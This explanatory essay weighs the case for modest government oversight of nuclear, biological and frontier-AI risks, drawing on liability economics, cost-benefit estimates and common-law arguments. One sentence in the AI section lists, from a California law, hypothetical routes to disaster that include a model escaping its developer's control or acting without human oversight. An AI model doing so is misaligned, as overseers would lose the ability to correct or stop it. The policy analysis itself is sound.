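# Government oversight of especially dangerous technologies: the case for it and its limits

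## What counts as a dangerous technology and as modest oversight

Government oversight of dangerous technologies is the set of duties a state places on people who build, handle or sell technology that could cause very large harm, beyond the laws that apply to everyone. The usual examples are nuclear technology, research on dangerous pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The duties range from reporting accidents to obtaining a licence before work begins, and in the strictest cases the state bans the work altogether.

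Most new technologies are not especially dangerous. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser, Beckstead and Ord (2014) point out that over 150 years, life expectancy in the United Kingdom rose from about 40 to 80, and average income rose more than sevenfold. They credit technology with a large part of these gains, which remain after subtracting the harm from every industrial accident in that period. They make an exception for harm on a scale that has not yet occurred, and so is not reflected in these figures.

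### Catastrophic risk, and who bears it

Legislators have set very different thresholds for what counts as "catastrophic". In 2022 Congress added a definition of global catastrophic risk to the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*: the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress reserved the term "existential risk" for human extinction, and listed emerging technologies among the threats, along with pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. California's legislature set a much lower threshold in SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, which counts a single incident if it contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

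The case for oversight depends less on the absolute size of a harm than on its size relative to the means of whoever causes it. From here on, "catastrophic risk" means a chance of harm too large for the responsible party to repair or pay for, such as mass death or economic ruin across a country. The richest AI companies could pay a billion-dollar judgment that a small laboratory could not, but nobody could make up for a million deaths.

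Such harm also falls mostly on strangers. Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision an externality. In *Liability for Accidents*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2005) lets *x* stand for what someone spends on care, *p(x)* for the chance of an accident given that spending, and *h* for the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the total, *x + p(x)h*, is as small as possible. If no law applies, the person making the decision pays only *x*, and so has little reason beyond conscience and self-preservation to spend anything.

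Liability is the duty, enforced by courts after harm has happened, to pay the victims. It makes the decision-maker take *h* into account, and someone who expects to pay for all the harm will choose the level of care that society would choose. This stops working when the injurer can't pay for all the harm. If the injurer owns only *y*, which is less than *h*, a court can take no more than *y*, and the injurer takes care as though the harm were only *y*. Economists and lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. In one of Shavell's examples, a firm with $100,000 in assets runs a 1% chance of releasing pollution that would do $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $10,000, but the firm's own expected loss is only $1,000. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) adds that victims may never sue, because the harm is hard to trace or is spread over many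 people.

### Control before the harm and after it

A state can act before harm occurs or wait until it has. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, classes licensing and testing before release as preventive, and incident reporting as responsive. Liability is partly both, because payment comes after the harm but the prospect of paying changes behaviour beforehand. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) offers a clearer test. Officials check compliance with a regulation whether or not anyone has been harmed, whereas a court examines negligence only after someone has been. For example, a police officer can fine a speeding driver who hit nobody, but a civil court would not examine whether that driver was negligent.

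Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention is more valuable when the harm can't be undone or happens too fast for anyone to respond, as with a cyberattack on a power grid. But lawmakers have to predict a harm to prevent it, and when a technology has many uses, their rules will probably restrict a good deal of harmless activity. Waiting lets them learn from what goes wrong, though people are hurt in the meantime.

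### A ladder of measures

The available measures form a rough ladder, weakest at the top of the table.

| Measure | What it requires | Who decides whether the work goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Telling an agency when something has gone wrong | The firm or laboratory |
| Published safety plan | Publishing how the firm will handle catastrophic risks, and keeping to it | The firm or laboratory |
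| Outside audit | Letting an independent party check the plan and the firm's conduct under it | The firm or laboratory |
| Inspection | Admitting officials to premises and records | The firm or laboratory, unless officials find a breach |
| Licensing | Getting permission first, and meeting conditions to keep it | The state, case by case |
| Cap or ban | Staying below a set limit, or not doing the work at all | The state, for everyone at once |
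| General surveillance | Living under constant monitoring, in case anyone misuses the technology | The state, by watching the whole population |

The biggest step is from inspection to licensing. Under inspection and weaker forms of oversight, work can proceed unless the state finds a reason to object, but under licensing and stricter forms the state must consent first.

The order of the lightest measures is less firm. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, treats reporting and publication as very light and audits as slightly heavier. A demanding publication rule may burden a company more than a demanding reporting rule, because a confidential report to an agency can contain details that would give away trade secrets if published. Whistleblower protection is also among the lightest measures, though it is barely a duty, since it only requires employers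 not to punish staff who report a danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, groups disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting under the motto "trust but verify".

Few people argue for general surveillance, but there is a serious argument for it. In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) reaches it by elimination. He considers controls on a few named technologies, then better defences, and fears that neither will keep up once a single person can cheaply build something that kills everyone. The remaining option is close monitoring of everybody, especially government officials. Huemer, who has long been sympathetic to libertarianism, ends by asking readers for a better idea.

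### What makes oversight modest

Oversight is modest when it covers few actors, leaves the activity lawful, and can be undone.

Modest oversight applies to only a few actors. Under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, proposed that developers of the most advanced AI models report their safety tests and security measures to it. Winter and Bullock estimate that this would require about five companies to each send one email every few months. Their estimate leaves out the work of preparing the reports, but even if it were ten times too low, the rule would not affect most of the industry. To identify the few actors it covers, a law generally needs an easily measured proxy for danger. SB 53 uses the amount of computation that went into training a model, and reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly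 revenue. Bommasani and colleagues describe such thresholds as often imperfect but necessary.

Reporting, published plans, audits and inspection count as modest oversight because they leave the activity lawful. Licensing can be modest or not, depending on its scope. A licence to handle one named virus is modest because it doesn't restrict the rest of biology. A licence that an AI company could get only by first proving its system safe, as in drug approval, would require permission across the whole field, and Winter and Bullock class it with the strict, precautionary policies they reject. Bans and general surveillance are clearly not modest, and neither is any cap tight enough to stop the leading firms from doing what they now do.

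It is harder to know in advance whether a measure can be undone. The government easily abandoned the reporting rule for AI developers after President Trump revoked the executive order on which it rested, but the rule was still only a proposal. Winter and Bullock themselves warn that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to remove than people expect, so a measure that looks reversible on paper can still outlast the reasons for it.

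### What "extra" is measured against

Extra oversight would add to laws that already apply to every business. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, someone who causes harm pays only if they took less care than courts require. Under strict liability, which courts apply mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives, they pay however careful they were. Product liability holds manufacturers responsible for harm from their products, so a patient who has a bad reaction to a drug can sue its maker. Criminal law adds the threat of prison, which Shavell notes may persuade people to take care when the risk of losing money would not.

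People who oppose new rules want to keep all of this. Winter and Bullock cite the example of Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who argues for "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards. Supporters and opponents of new rules disagree over what to add, and the clearest gap is conduct that endangers the public but doesn't yet break any law. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock judged that a company could probably have released an equally capable model to the public without warning and without breaking any law.

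Nuclear plants and dangerous pathogens have had their own regulators and rules for decades. Those rules also count as extra oversight, because "extra" here means beyond the general law, not beyond the rules already in force. Their record is therefore some of the best evidence on what extra oversight achieves.

### The standard cases and their choke points

A choke point is a scarce input, or a small set of suppliers, that a dangerous activity depends on and an overseer can monitor. Where one exists, a government can monitor a few sites or sellers and leave everyone else alone. Otherwise, it must either monitor a great many people or miss most of the danger. How well modest oversight can work therefore depends heavily on how tight the choke point is.

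**Nuclear technology** gave people, for the first time, the means to kill most of humanity. The first atomic bombs were about a thousand times as destructive as earlier weapons, and hydrogen bombs were about a thousand times as destructive again, according to *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Reactors carry a smaller danger, the release of radioactive material. The choke point for weapons is fissile material, because a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and takes an industrial plant to concentrate, while plutonium-239 has to be made in a reactor. Governments can find and guard these facilities, which keeps fissile material from people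 who know how to build a bomb.

**Dangerous biology** is on the list because natural disease has already killed on this scale. Smallpox alone killed more than 300 million people in the twentieth century. Natural selection restrains pathogens to a degree, since a germ that kills all its hosts dies with them, but engineering could remove that restraint. Beckstead and Ord cite an Australian team that modified mousepox, which is normally harmless to mice, and reported in 2001 that the altered virus had unintentionally become lethal, killing 60% of them, including animals immune to the original. The choke points are collections of live pathogens and the companies that make synthetic DNA to order, because a person with no sample of a virus has to get its genetic material from somewhere. These choke points allow less control than the nuclear one because a virus, unlike plutonium, copies itself,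 and the equipment needed is modest compared with what a bomb requires.

**Advanced AI** is the newest and most disputed case. The concern is frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. SB 53 lists the main routes to disaster: a model might give expert help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. Training such a model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which few firms design and few data centres hold in quantity, so the chips and the largest training runs are the choke point. Curl and Rozenshtein caution that rules become less precise the further up this supply chain they apply, because a chip maker cannot tell a dangerous model from a useful one. Controls at the choke point also work far better on training a model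 than on its later use, because a finished model is a file that people can copy and run on much less hardware. The cost of entry can also change. The Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the model beneath its R1 system, which appeared in January 2025, though that figure excludes the earlier research.

### Three positions

Supporters of modest oversight argue that a few cheap, reversible duties on the few actors at the choke points are justified, because courts act only after the harm is done, and the harm could be too large for anyone to pay for. Opponents of new rules argue that existing law, insurance and better defences will protect people more reliably than officials who must guess which technologies are dangerous. Advocates of much stronger control argue that light duties will not stop a catastrophe that must not happen even once. They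 think governments must be ready to forbid the most dangerous work or, in the most extreme version of this view, to monitor everyone.

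## The case for modest oversight

The case starts from a mismatch between what a company can lose in a disaster and what everyone else can lose. Society wants to minimise *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. In the model that Shavell published in 1983, a company that faces lawsuits works with a different sum. It owns assets *y*, and if it causes harm its victims sue with probability *q*, so it chooses the level of care that minimises

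*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. When victims always sue and the company can always pay, the company's sum is the same as society's. Otherwise it takes too little care. A company with $20 billion will take the same precautions against a $1 trillion disaster as against a $20 billion one.

Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a company may also take up work it should have left alone. He imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company might never have built the plant if it had expected to pay for all the losses. It also has little reason to buy full insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses it would otherwise leave to its victims.

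### When rules do better than lawsuits

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine whether courts or regulators do better. Regulators can require a precaution even when a company is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause, but they usually know less about the work than the people doing it.

- **Knowledge.** Liability leaves the decision to whoever runs the activity, which is an advantage if that person understands the danger best. No authority could know how likely one particular tree is to fall on the neighbour's garage. But everybody knows that it is dangerous to drive explosives through a tunnel, and a health agency may understand a slow-acting poison better than the factory that uses it.
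- **Ability to pay.** The more the harm exceeds the injurer's assets, the stronger the case for rules.
- **The chance of a lawsuit.** The less likely victims are to sue, the stronger the case for rules. An injury that appears decades later, for example, may never reach a court.
- **Administrative cost.** This favours liability. If precautions prevented every accident, the courts would have nothing to do, while the state would still have to pay its inspectors.

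For catastrophic risks, there is a strong reason to use rules rather than rely on lawsuits, because the company responsible may be unable to pay for the damage. Often it may also escape being sued. The administrative cost of a rule matters less when it covers only a handful of companies. The strongest argument against new rules is that the developers of a frontier AI model know far more about it than any official does.

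Shavell tentatively suggests that the law already follows this pattern. Courts handle most everyday accidents, while regulators also oversee dams, hotels, drugs and nuclear plants. He adds that pressure from interest groups has also shaped the law, so the pattern is only weak evidence that lawmakers got the balance right.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI company has $20 billion in assets. If it spends nothing on safety, its work has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Every $50 million it spends on safety cuts the remaining chance by about 63%, so if it spends *x*, the chance is *p(x)* = 1% × exp(−*x* / $50 million). The victims always sue, and the company has to pay whether or not it was careless.

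Society would want the company to keep spending on precautions until one more dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm, which happens at about $265 million. The company does the same calculation with $20 billion instead of $1 trillion, so it stops at about $69 million.

| | Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | $0 | 1 in 100 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
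| Liability alone | $69 million | 1 in 400 | $2.5 billion | $2.57 billion |
| Required spending of $150 million | $150 million | about 1 in 2,000 | $498 million | $648 million |
| Ideal | $265 million | 1 in 20,000 | $50 million | $315 million |

Liability cuts the total cost from $10 billion to $2.57 billion, but that is still eight times the ideal. Even an imprecise standard can be much better than none. Suppose a regulator can't work out the ideal amount of care and requires $150 million, which is far too low. The total still falls to $648 million, and about 85% of the avoidable cost disappears. Any requirement between $69 million and about $2.57 billion would beat liability alone, because even a wasteful amount of care costs little compared with a trillion-dollar disaster.

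The result depends on whether the required spending improves safety. If half of the $150 million went on useless paperwork, the total would be about $2.38 billion, hardly better than with liability alone. The regulator must also identify the dangerous company, although the saving from regulating one such company would cover the cost of imposing the rule on about a dozen harmless ones.

The example also overstates how well liability works, because it assumes that victims always sue. If there were only a 50% chance that they would sue, the company would spend about $35 million and the risk would double to 1 in 200.

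The ordinary rule of negligence would give the company a stronger incentive to take care than the strict rule in the example. Shavell's 1986 paper explains that a company gains a lot by reaching the proper level of care under negligence, because it then owes nothing. Here, however, the company would still choose to be negligent. Proper care would cost $265 million, while spending $69 million on care and expecting to lose another $50 million in court would cost only $119 million. The company would need assets of about $370 billion before proper care became the cheaper choice.

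### How strict the rule should be

Shavell found that a state usually does best to use rules and lawsuits together. In his model, some parties are more dangerous than others, but the regulator can't tell which and has to set one standard for everyone. If the standard is the only control, the best one suits a party of average danger, so the safest parties spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous spend too little. If parties also expect lawsuits, the more dangerous ones will go beyond the minimum, so the regulator can set it lower.

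In Shavell's numerical example, an accident could do $10,000 to $100,000 of damage. Without liability, the best standard requires $86.12 of spending on care. If each party has $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70 and changes the behaviour only of the few who could do less than about $13,000 of damage. If each party has $60,000 and only a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard is again $86.12, and liability adds nothing because nobody spends more on care than the standard requires.

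This is a good argument for a low legal minimum backed by lawsuits in many dangerous trades, but a weaker one where the harm could be catastrophic. The more the harm exceeds the company's assets, the less liability adds to safety and the more safety depends on the standard. In the worked example, the best rule would require $265 million rather than $150 million. Shavell's model therefore supports having a rule but gives little support for keeping it modest.

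The better reason for modest oversight is that no one knows much at first. Shavell extends the model to a case in which the regulator knows something about the danger that the companies don't. The best standard is higher if the companies underestimate the danger, but zero if they overestimate it by enough, because fear of lawsuits already makes them more careful than they need to be. A regulator who doesn't yet know which is true has good reason to start with measures that produce information.

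Reporting duties and published safety plans do this, although neither is a precaution in itself. They help officials estimate *p(x)*, and they raise *q*, because records help victims prove who did what. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about AI companies, whose secrecy makes it hard to check their safety claims or to decide who should pay after an accident. Kierans and colleagues also note that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is usual. Although tugboats commonly went without a working radio receiver, a court in 1932 faulted one tug's operators for lacking one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A court can measure conduct against a published safety standard, even a voluntary one.

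### Companies that fear ruin, and companies worth a trillion dollars

People who run dangerous businesses have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe, since they could lose the company, their reputation and perhaps their lives. The model already includes much of this, because a company's reputation is one of its assets and a company can't lose more than all of its assets. A $20 billion accident would ruin the company in the example as completely as a $1 trillion one.

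The model leaves out managers' conscience and fear for their own lives, which could matter a lot. Suppose the managers wanted to prevent the disaster as much as if they had another $100 billion at stake. They would spend about $159 million on care, so a rule requiring $150 million would change nothing. A modest rule therefore costs a careful company almost nothing, but it also does almost nothing to reduce the risk from that company.

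Safety rules are meant to restrain careless companies, which competition can favour. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, describes two ways this could happen with advanced AI. The first is that companies or countries racing to be first may cut corners on safety. The second is what economists call the winner's curse. If ten companies could each release the same dangerous system, and each honestly estimates the danger, some estimates will be too high and some too low. The company with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, so the public is exposed to the most optimistic company's judgment even if the ten are right on average. A common minimum standard limits the risks that company can take, and lets the others stay careful without losing as much ground to it.

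Some AI companies are now worth more than a trillion dollars, which makes it odd to call them judgment-proof. Their share prices would collapse after a catastrophe, so victims would collect only a fraction of that value. This limits compensation, but it shouldn't weaken deterrence, because the owners would lose the money whether it went to victims or disappeared in the market. If the company in the example had $1 trillion to lose, it would take ideal care.

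The better reply is that some harms are even larger. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. If a $1 trillion company risked a disaster of that size, with the other numbers unchanged, it would spend $265 million on care when it should spend about $404 million. Under liability alone, the total expected cost would be about $1.07 billion. That is a little over twice the ideal of $454 million, which is a real gap but much smaller than the earlier eightfold one. Requiring the company to spend $150 million on care would not help, because it would already be spending more.

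The judgment-proof argument holds that liability deters a company too little when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. This argument is weaker for the largest companies, which can pay for more of that harm. A low minimum requirement matters most for companies that can afford to build something dangerous but couldn't pay for the damage it might do.

### Why someone will misuse a powerful technology

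Huemer bases his argument on people who want to kill a great many others and don't expect to survive. Unlike the companies Shavell discusses, they intend harm and have nothing to lose.

Huemer expects three trends in technology to continue. New tools are more potent, so they have larger effects. They are more efficient, so a given effect takes less money, time and skill. And they are "pervertable", his word for being as useful for harm as for good. A jet airliner must carry a lot of energy to take hundreds of people across an ocean, and the hijackers of September 11, 2001 used that energy as a weapon. Huemer notes that until now only governments have been able to kill more than a few thousand people. If the three trends continue for long enough, one person will be able to kill everyone, cheaply and easily.

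The other half of Huemer's argument is that people differ, so a few would use such a weapon even if most wouldn't. He doesn't claim that humans in general are wicked or suicidal. If only one person in a hundred million would use it, that is eighty people in a population of 8 billion. When a reader suggested that upbringing might solve the problem, Huemer answered that culture and evolution already make murder and suicide rare, but can't make them rare enough if everybody has the means to end the world.

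There is some evidence that such people exist and that lack of means has held them back. Shulman and Thornley mention Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that tried to cause mass deaths with biological agents and failed partly because it lacked the technology and expertise. They think a significant number of people could now cause a biological catastrophe, and they expect that number to grow.

Huemer has strong libertarian sympathies, but even he regards targeted control as the natural place to begin. Governments would tightly control only the few technologies that could kill millions and leave the rest alone. He thinks this has worked so far because there have been so few such technologies, chiefly nuclear weapons. He doubts that it will keep working, and that doubt leads him towards constant monitoring of everyone.

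Huemer's forecast is much less certain than his account of the present. Defences improve too, although he thinks that destroying things will generally remain cheaper than protecting them. Another reader suggested that civilisation might grow as fast as the power of its weapons, so that one attacker could never destroy all of it. Huemer replied that the means to kill everyone on one planet look much closer than settlements on others. Supporters of modest oversight need only claim that a few technologies already let small groups do what once took a state, and that access to them is still limited enough to monitor.

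### Counting only people alive today

Huemer opens by calculating that if humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and 80-year lives, 100 trillion people have yet to live. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. Many people don't accept that failing to create future people is a loss of this kind, so an argument that relied on that premise would persuade few of them.

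Shulman and Thornley want governments to do more, but they object to using such reasoning in public policy because it would justify too much. They argue that voters would remove a government that took it seriously, since that government would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and might build sealed underground colonies to restart civilisation.

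Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as the judge Richard Posner did in a 2004 book on catastrophes. American agencies value safety in dollars by looking at how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or how much extra salary they demand to accept a slightly higher one. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure in 2021 was about $7 million for each life saved. Shulman and Thornley then ask how much it would be worth to prevent a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

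One cost-benefit analysis lists measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, with an expected total cost of less than $400 billion over a decade. It assumes that together these measures would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9, so among 330 million people the measures would save about 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

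The result of this calculation depends most on the assumed reduction of one in a thousand. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar and think the true figure is about five times higher, but they have no measurement to support either number. On their cautious figures, the measures would cost more than they are worth if the reduction were smaller than about one in 1,600.

Supporters of oversight have firmer evidence on pandemics, because they don't have to forecast an unprecedented event. The world has had about one pandemic as bad as COVID-19 per century, which suggests a 1% chance each year. If each one costs the United States $16 trillion, reducing that chance to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year.

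The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar result for AI with a different method in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). During the pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output when faced with a roughly 0.3% risk of death. At the usual official value of $10 million per life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the average American produces in a year. How much society should actually spend depends on the size of the risk, how much of it money can remove, and how quickly.

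Jones ran his model 10 million times with different values for its inputs, giving no weight to future generations. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of national output a year, and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With his central assumptions for everything else, the best level falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% rather than 1%.

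Both calculations are about spending, and Shulman and Thornley mostly want public investment in things such as vaccines, protective equipment, disease monitoring and safety research. The calculations show that prevention is worth a lot of money to people alive today, but not that regulation is a good way to achieve it. Jones comes closest to making the case for regulation when he says that AI companies impose huge externalities and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, though he leaves open which intervention would be best.

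### When one error is final

Societies have learned to manage most dangers by trial and error. Kierans and colleagues attribute the strict rules for aircraft software to lessons from aviation's long history. This works because investigators, the industry and the public can still change the rules after even a terrible crash. Trial and error is impossible if the first disaster kills the people who would have learned from it, and unacceptable if it kills millions.

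In finance, an option is a right, bought now, to do something later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies this idea to regulation. He thinks that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an option to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this as paying a premium to stay flexible while new information comes in.

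Another invented example shows what such an option could be worth. Suppose a new technology has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, in which case it would do $500 billion of harm. A reporting system costs $2 billion and gives officials an even chance of noticing the danger in time to stop it. The system is worth 10% × 50% × $500 billion, or $25 billion, which is far more than it costs, even though it will prevent no harm 19 times out of 20. But the option is worth nothing if officials learn nothing useful from the reports, or lack the power or nerve to act on them.

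The option argument supports a much weaker requirement than the familiar form of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein (2003) sums up as "better safe than sorry". Under that principle, governments should be cautious until someone has established that a technology is safe. The work can continue under the option argument, provided the state can still intervene later.

Economists have found that uncertainty can support either caution or waiting to learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, concluded that uncertain environmental costs justify a more conservative approach to activities whose damage is permanent. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) describe a reason to wait. If scientists will soon know more, it may be better to "learn then act" and avoid sacrifices that turn out to be unnecessary.

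A government can wait to act if knowledge about the danger will come from tests, near misses and small accidents, but waiting is no use if that knowledge will come only from the disaster itself. Modest oversight is a form of learning before acting in which the state pays to make sure it learns.

But irreversibility doesn't always favour regulation. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, concedes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A patient's death while regulators delay a cure is also permanent. Jones reports that in his earlier work on AI, fairly large risks of catastrophe could be worth taking if the technology also reduced ordinary deaths. Safety rules can be hard to reverse too. Irreversibility is therefore a much clearer argument for reporting and inspection, which need not delay useful work, than for a licence that takes years to get.

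### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Huemer's figure of 100 trillion lives is open to the objection that a large enough harm would seem to justify any expense to prevent it, however small its chance. Shulman and Thornley make a similar objection to long-term reasoning in politics. Their own method limits spending on safety to not much more than people would choose to pay on their own behalf. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend can be zero, as it was in a third of his runs.

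Published estimates of catastrophic risk are not especially tiny, either. Shulman and Thornley combine the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%) into a 17% chance of a global catastrophe within a century. They call the AI figure the most speculative, and note that in an earlier survey of AI researchers, small changes in wording shifted the forecasts by an implausible amount. The estimates for pandemics and nuclear war rest on more than opinion, since there are records of pathogens escaping from laboratories and of false alarms in nuclear forces.

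The objection still has some force when only living people count. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would cost Americans nearly $1.3 quadrillion. Before discounting, a rule that cost $1 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by about one in 1.3 million. Nobody could measure so small a reduction, or rule out an equally small increase if the rule, say, slowed work on a vaccine or drove research to a country with worse laboratories.

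When the stakes are this high, the burden of a modest rule matters little, and the case for it depends almost entirely on whether it reduces the danger or adds to it. To show that it reduces the danger, supporters have to identify a particular route to disaster and explain how the rule would block it. Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do can't show this. The explanation is easier to give for a laboratory that stores a known lethal virus than for an AI system whose worst uses can still only be forecast.

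## The case against new rules: courts, insurers and better defences

Most opponents of new rules would rely on some mix of courts, insurance and better defences. They doubt officials' foresight, and they point out that rules that delay a technology also delay any protection it would bring.

### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic version of this argument in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", which forbids people to try anything until they have shown that it is safe. *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, a Reason article attacking a proposed AI law in Hawaii, quotes his reasoning. Nobody can be sure how an experiment will turn out before running it, so a strict ban on error would stop all experiments. A milder version would make new things harder to try, so people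 would try fewer of them and go on living with old dangers that an invention might have reduced.

Wildavsky also held that "wealthier is healthier". As the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* explains the idea, people with more money eat better, live in safer places and see doctors more often, so a rule that makes a country poorer will also cause some deaths. He thought a safety rule should at least save more people than it kills. A 1988 Cato Institute review of *Searching for Safety* complained that he weakened his own case against exhaustive testing by paying too little attention to better diagnostics and drugs.

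Wildavsky usually preferred resilience, the ability to recover and learn from harm, to predicting and preventing it. But he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large harms, according to Contemporary Thinkers' summary of *Searching for Safety*. The most likely exceptions are catastrophic risks, where the first error may leave no chance to recover. His argument is also a much stronger objection to licensing, which can stop people from trying a technology, than to a duty to report accidents, which helps others learn from them.

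*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes the warning in Thierer's 2014 book that rules based on fear will sacrifice people's "freedom to experiment". Under Thierer's principle of "permissionless innovation", the law would presume new algorithms "innocent until proven guilty", and governments would act on actual evidence of harm. The Hawaii bill would instead have required innovators to show that their products do no harm.

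Thierer's standard comes too late for a harm that has never happened, unless test results and near misses count as evidence. If they do, somebody has to collect them, which is the purpose of a reporting duty.

### Laws that outlast their reasons

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that lawmakers are much more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. They compare passing detailed AI statutes now to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". Once a statute is in force, companies arrange their business around it and the people who handle compliance gain an interest in keeping it, so a badly designed law can survive long after the technology has changed.

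A large state's mistakes can also affect other states. California once set a flammability rule for furniture fabric, and manufacturers treated it as a national standard. Households across the country ended up with potentially toxic flame retardants, and people understood the harm to health only later. Even deliberately general wording can become outdated. Congress wrote the 1976 Copyright Act to cover media "later developed", but courts have struggled to apply it to works that people make with AI.

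Dickinson and Frazier also warn against demanding paperwork that nobody has the skill to judge. An environmental impact statement, which American law requires for some projects, may cost $250,000 to $2 million, yet government auditors found little information on the costs and benefits of the process. An agency that collects AI safety reports without hiring people who understand them would only appear to provide oversight.

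These examples show that bad rules can spread and persist, but Dickinson and Frazier chose them because they went wrong, so the examples don't show how often early laws turn out to be mistakes. A good rule from a large state would also spread in the same way. Dickinson and Frazier accept that expiry dates and compulsory reviews would help, though they expect few legislators to do the work involved.

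### What courts can already do

The alternative is the common law, the principles that judges have built up case by case. Dickinson argues that these principles concern the wrong someone has done, not the tool they used. A robber who threatens a victim with a 3D-printed gun commits the same wrong as one who uses a sword.

Dickinson thinks existing law can deal even with defamation by a chatbot, which looks like a harder case. In 1983 a Georgia court considered a telephone directory that had misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The phone company could be liable even though no employee had meant to write the insult. Similarly, an AI company could be liable if a faulty design made its chatbot defame someone, or if the company learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it.

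Physical accidents are harder, because sometimes nobody can find the fault. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and engineers can't trace the error to a particular decision. Dickinson lists several ways a court could respond. It could leave the victim to claim on private insurance, since nobody has proved a wrong. It could impose strict liability on the maker. Or it could apply *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine under which the court presumes carelessness if that kind of accident normally happens only through negligence. The defendant then has to prove that it was careful. Plaintiffs used this doctrine in the lawsuits over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars. Another scholar, Mihailis Diamantis, suggests comparing the machine's performance with that of humans and other algorithms, so that the court wouldn't have to examine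 how the machine works.

Dickinson and Frazier see other advantages in this approach. A standard such as "reasonable care" can apply to machines that nobody has yet imagined. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that no legislator could have predicted, and plaintiffs are seeking compensation for real losses rather than political credit.

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out a gap in how the common law treats software. Developers disclaim all liability in the contracts that users must accept. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the twentieth century, but those for software still stand. But a contract with a customer doesn't bind strangers, so this gap matters less for the harms at issue here.

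Supporters of the common law also disagree about whom to sue. In the Reason article, AI researcher Jeremy Howard says that the maker of a general-purpose model can no more prevent misuse than the maker of a word processor can. He fears that liability for misuse would leave such tools to large firms with many lawyers. But lawsuits can't deter misuse if the developer isn't liable and the attacker is dead or penniless.

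A larger weakness is that courts act only after harm. Dickinson and Frazier reply that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is making a mistake permanent. They also concede that new, systemic risks may call for targeted, temporary statutes, with the common law as a baseline. This position is close to support for modest oversight. On catastrophic risks, they differ from supporters of such oversight mainly over how much evidence a legislature needs before acting and how long its rules should last.

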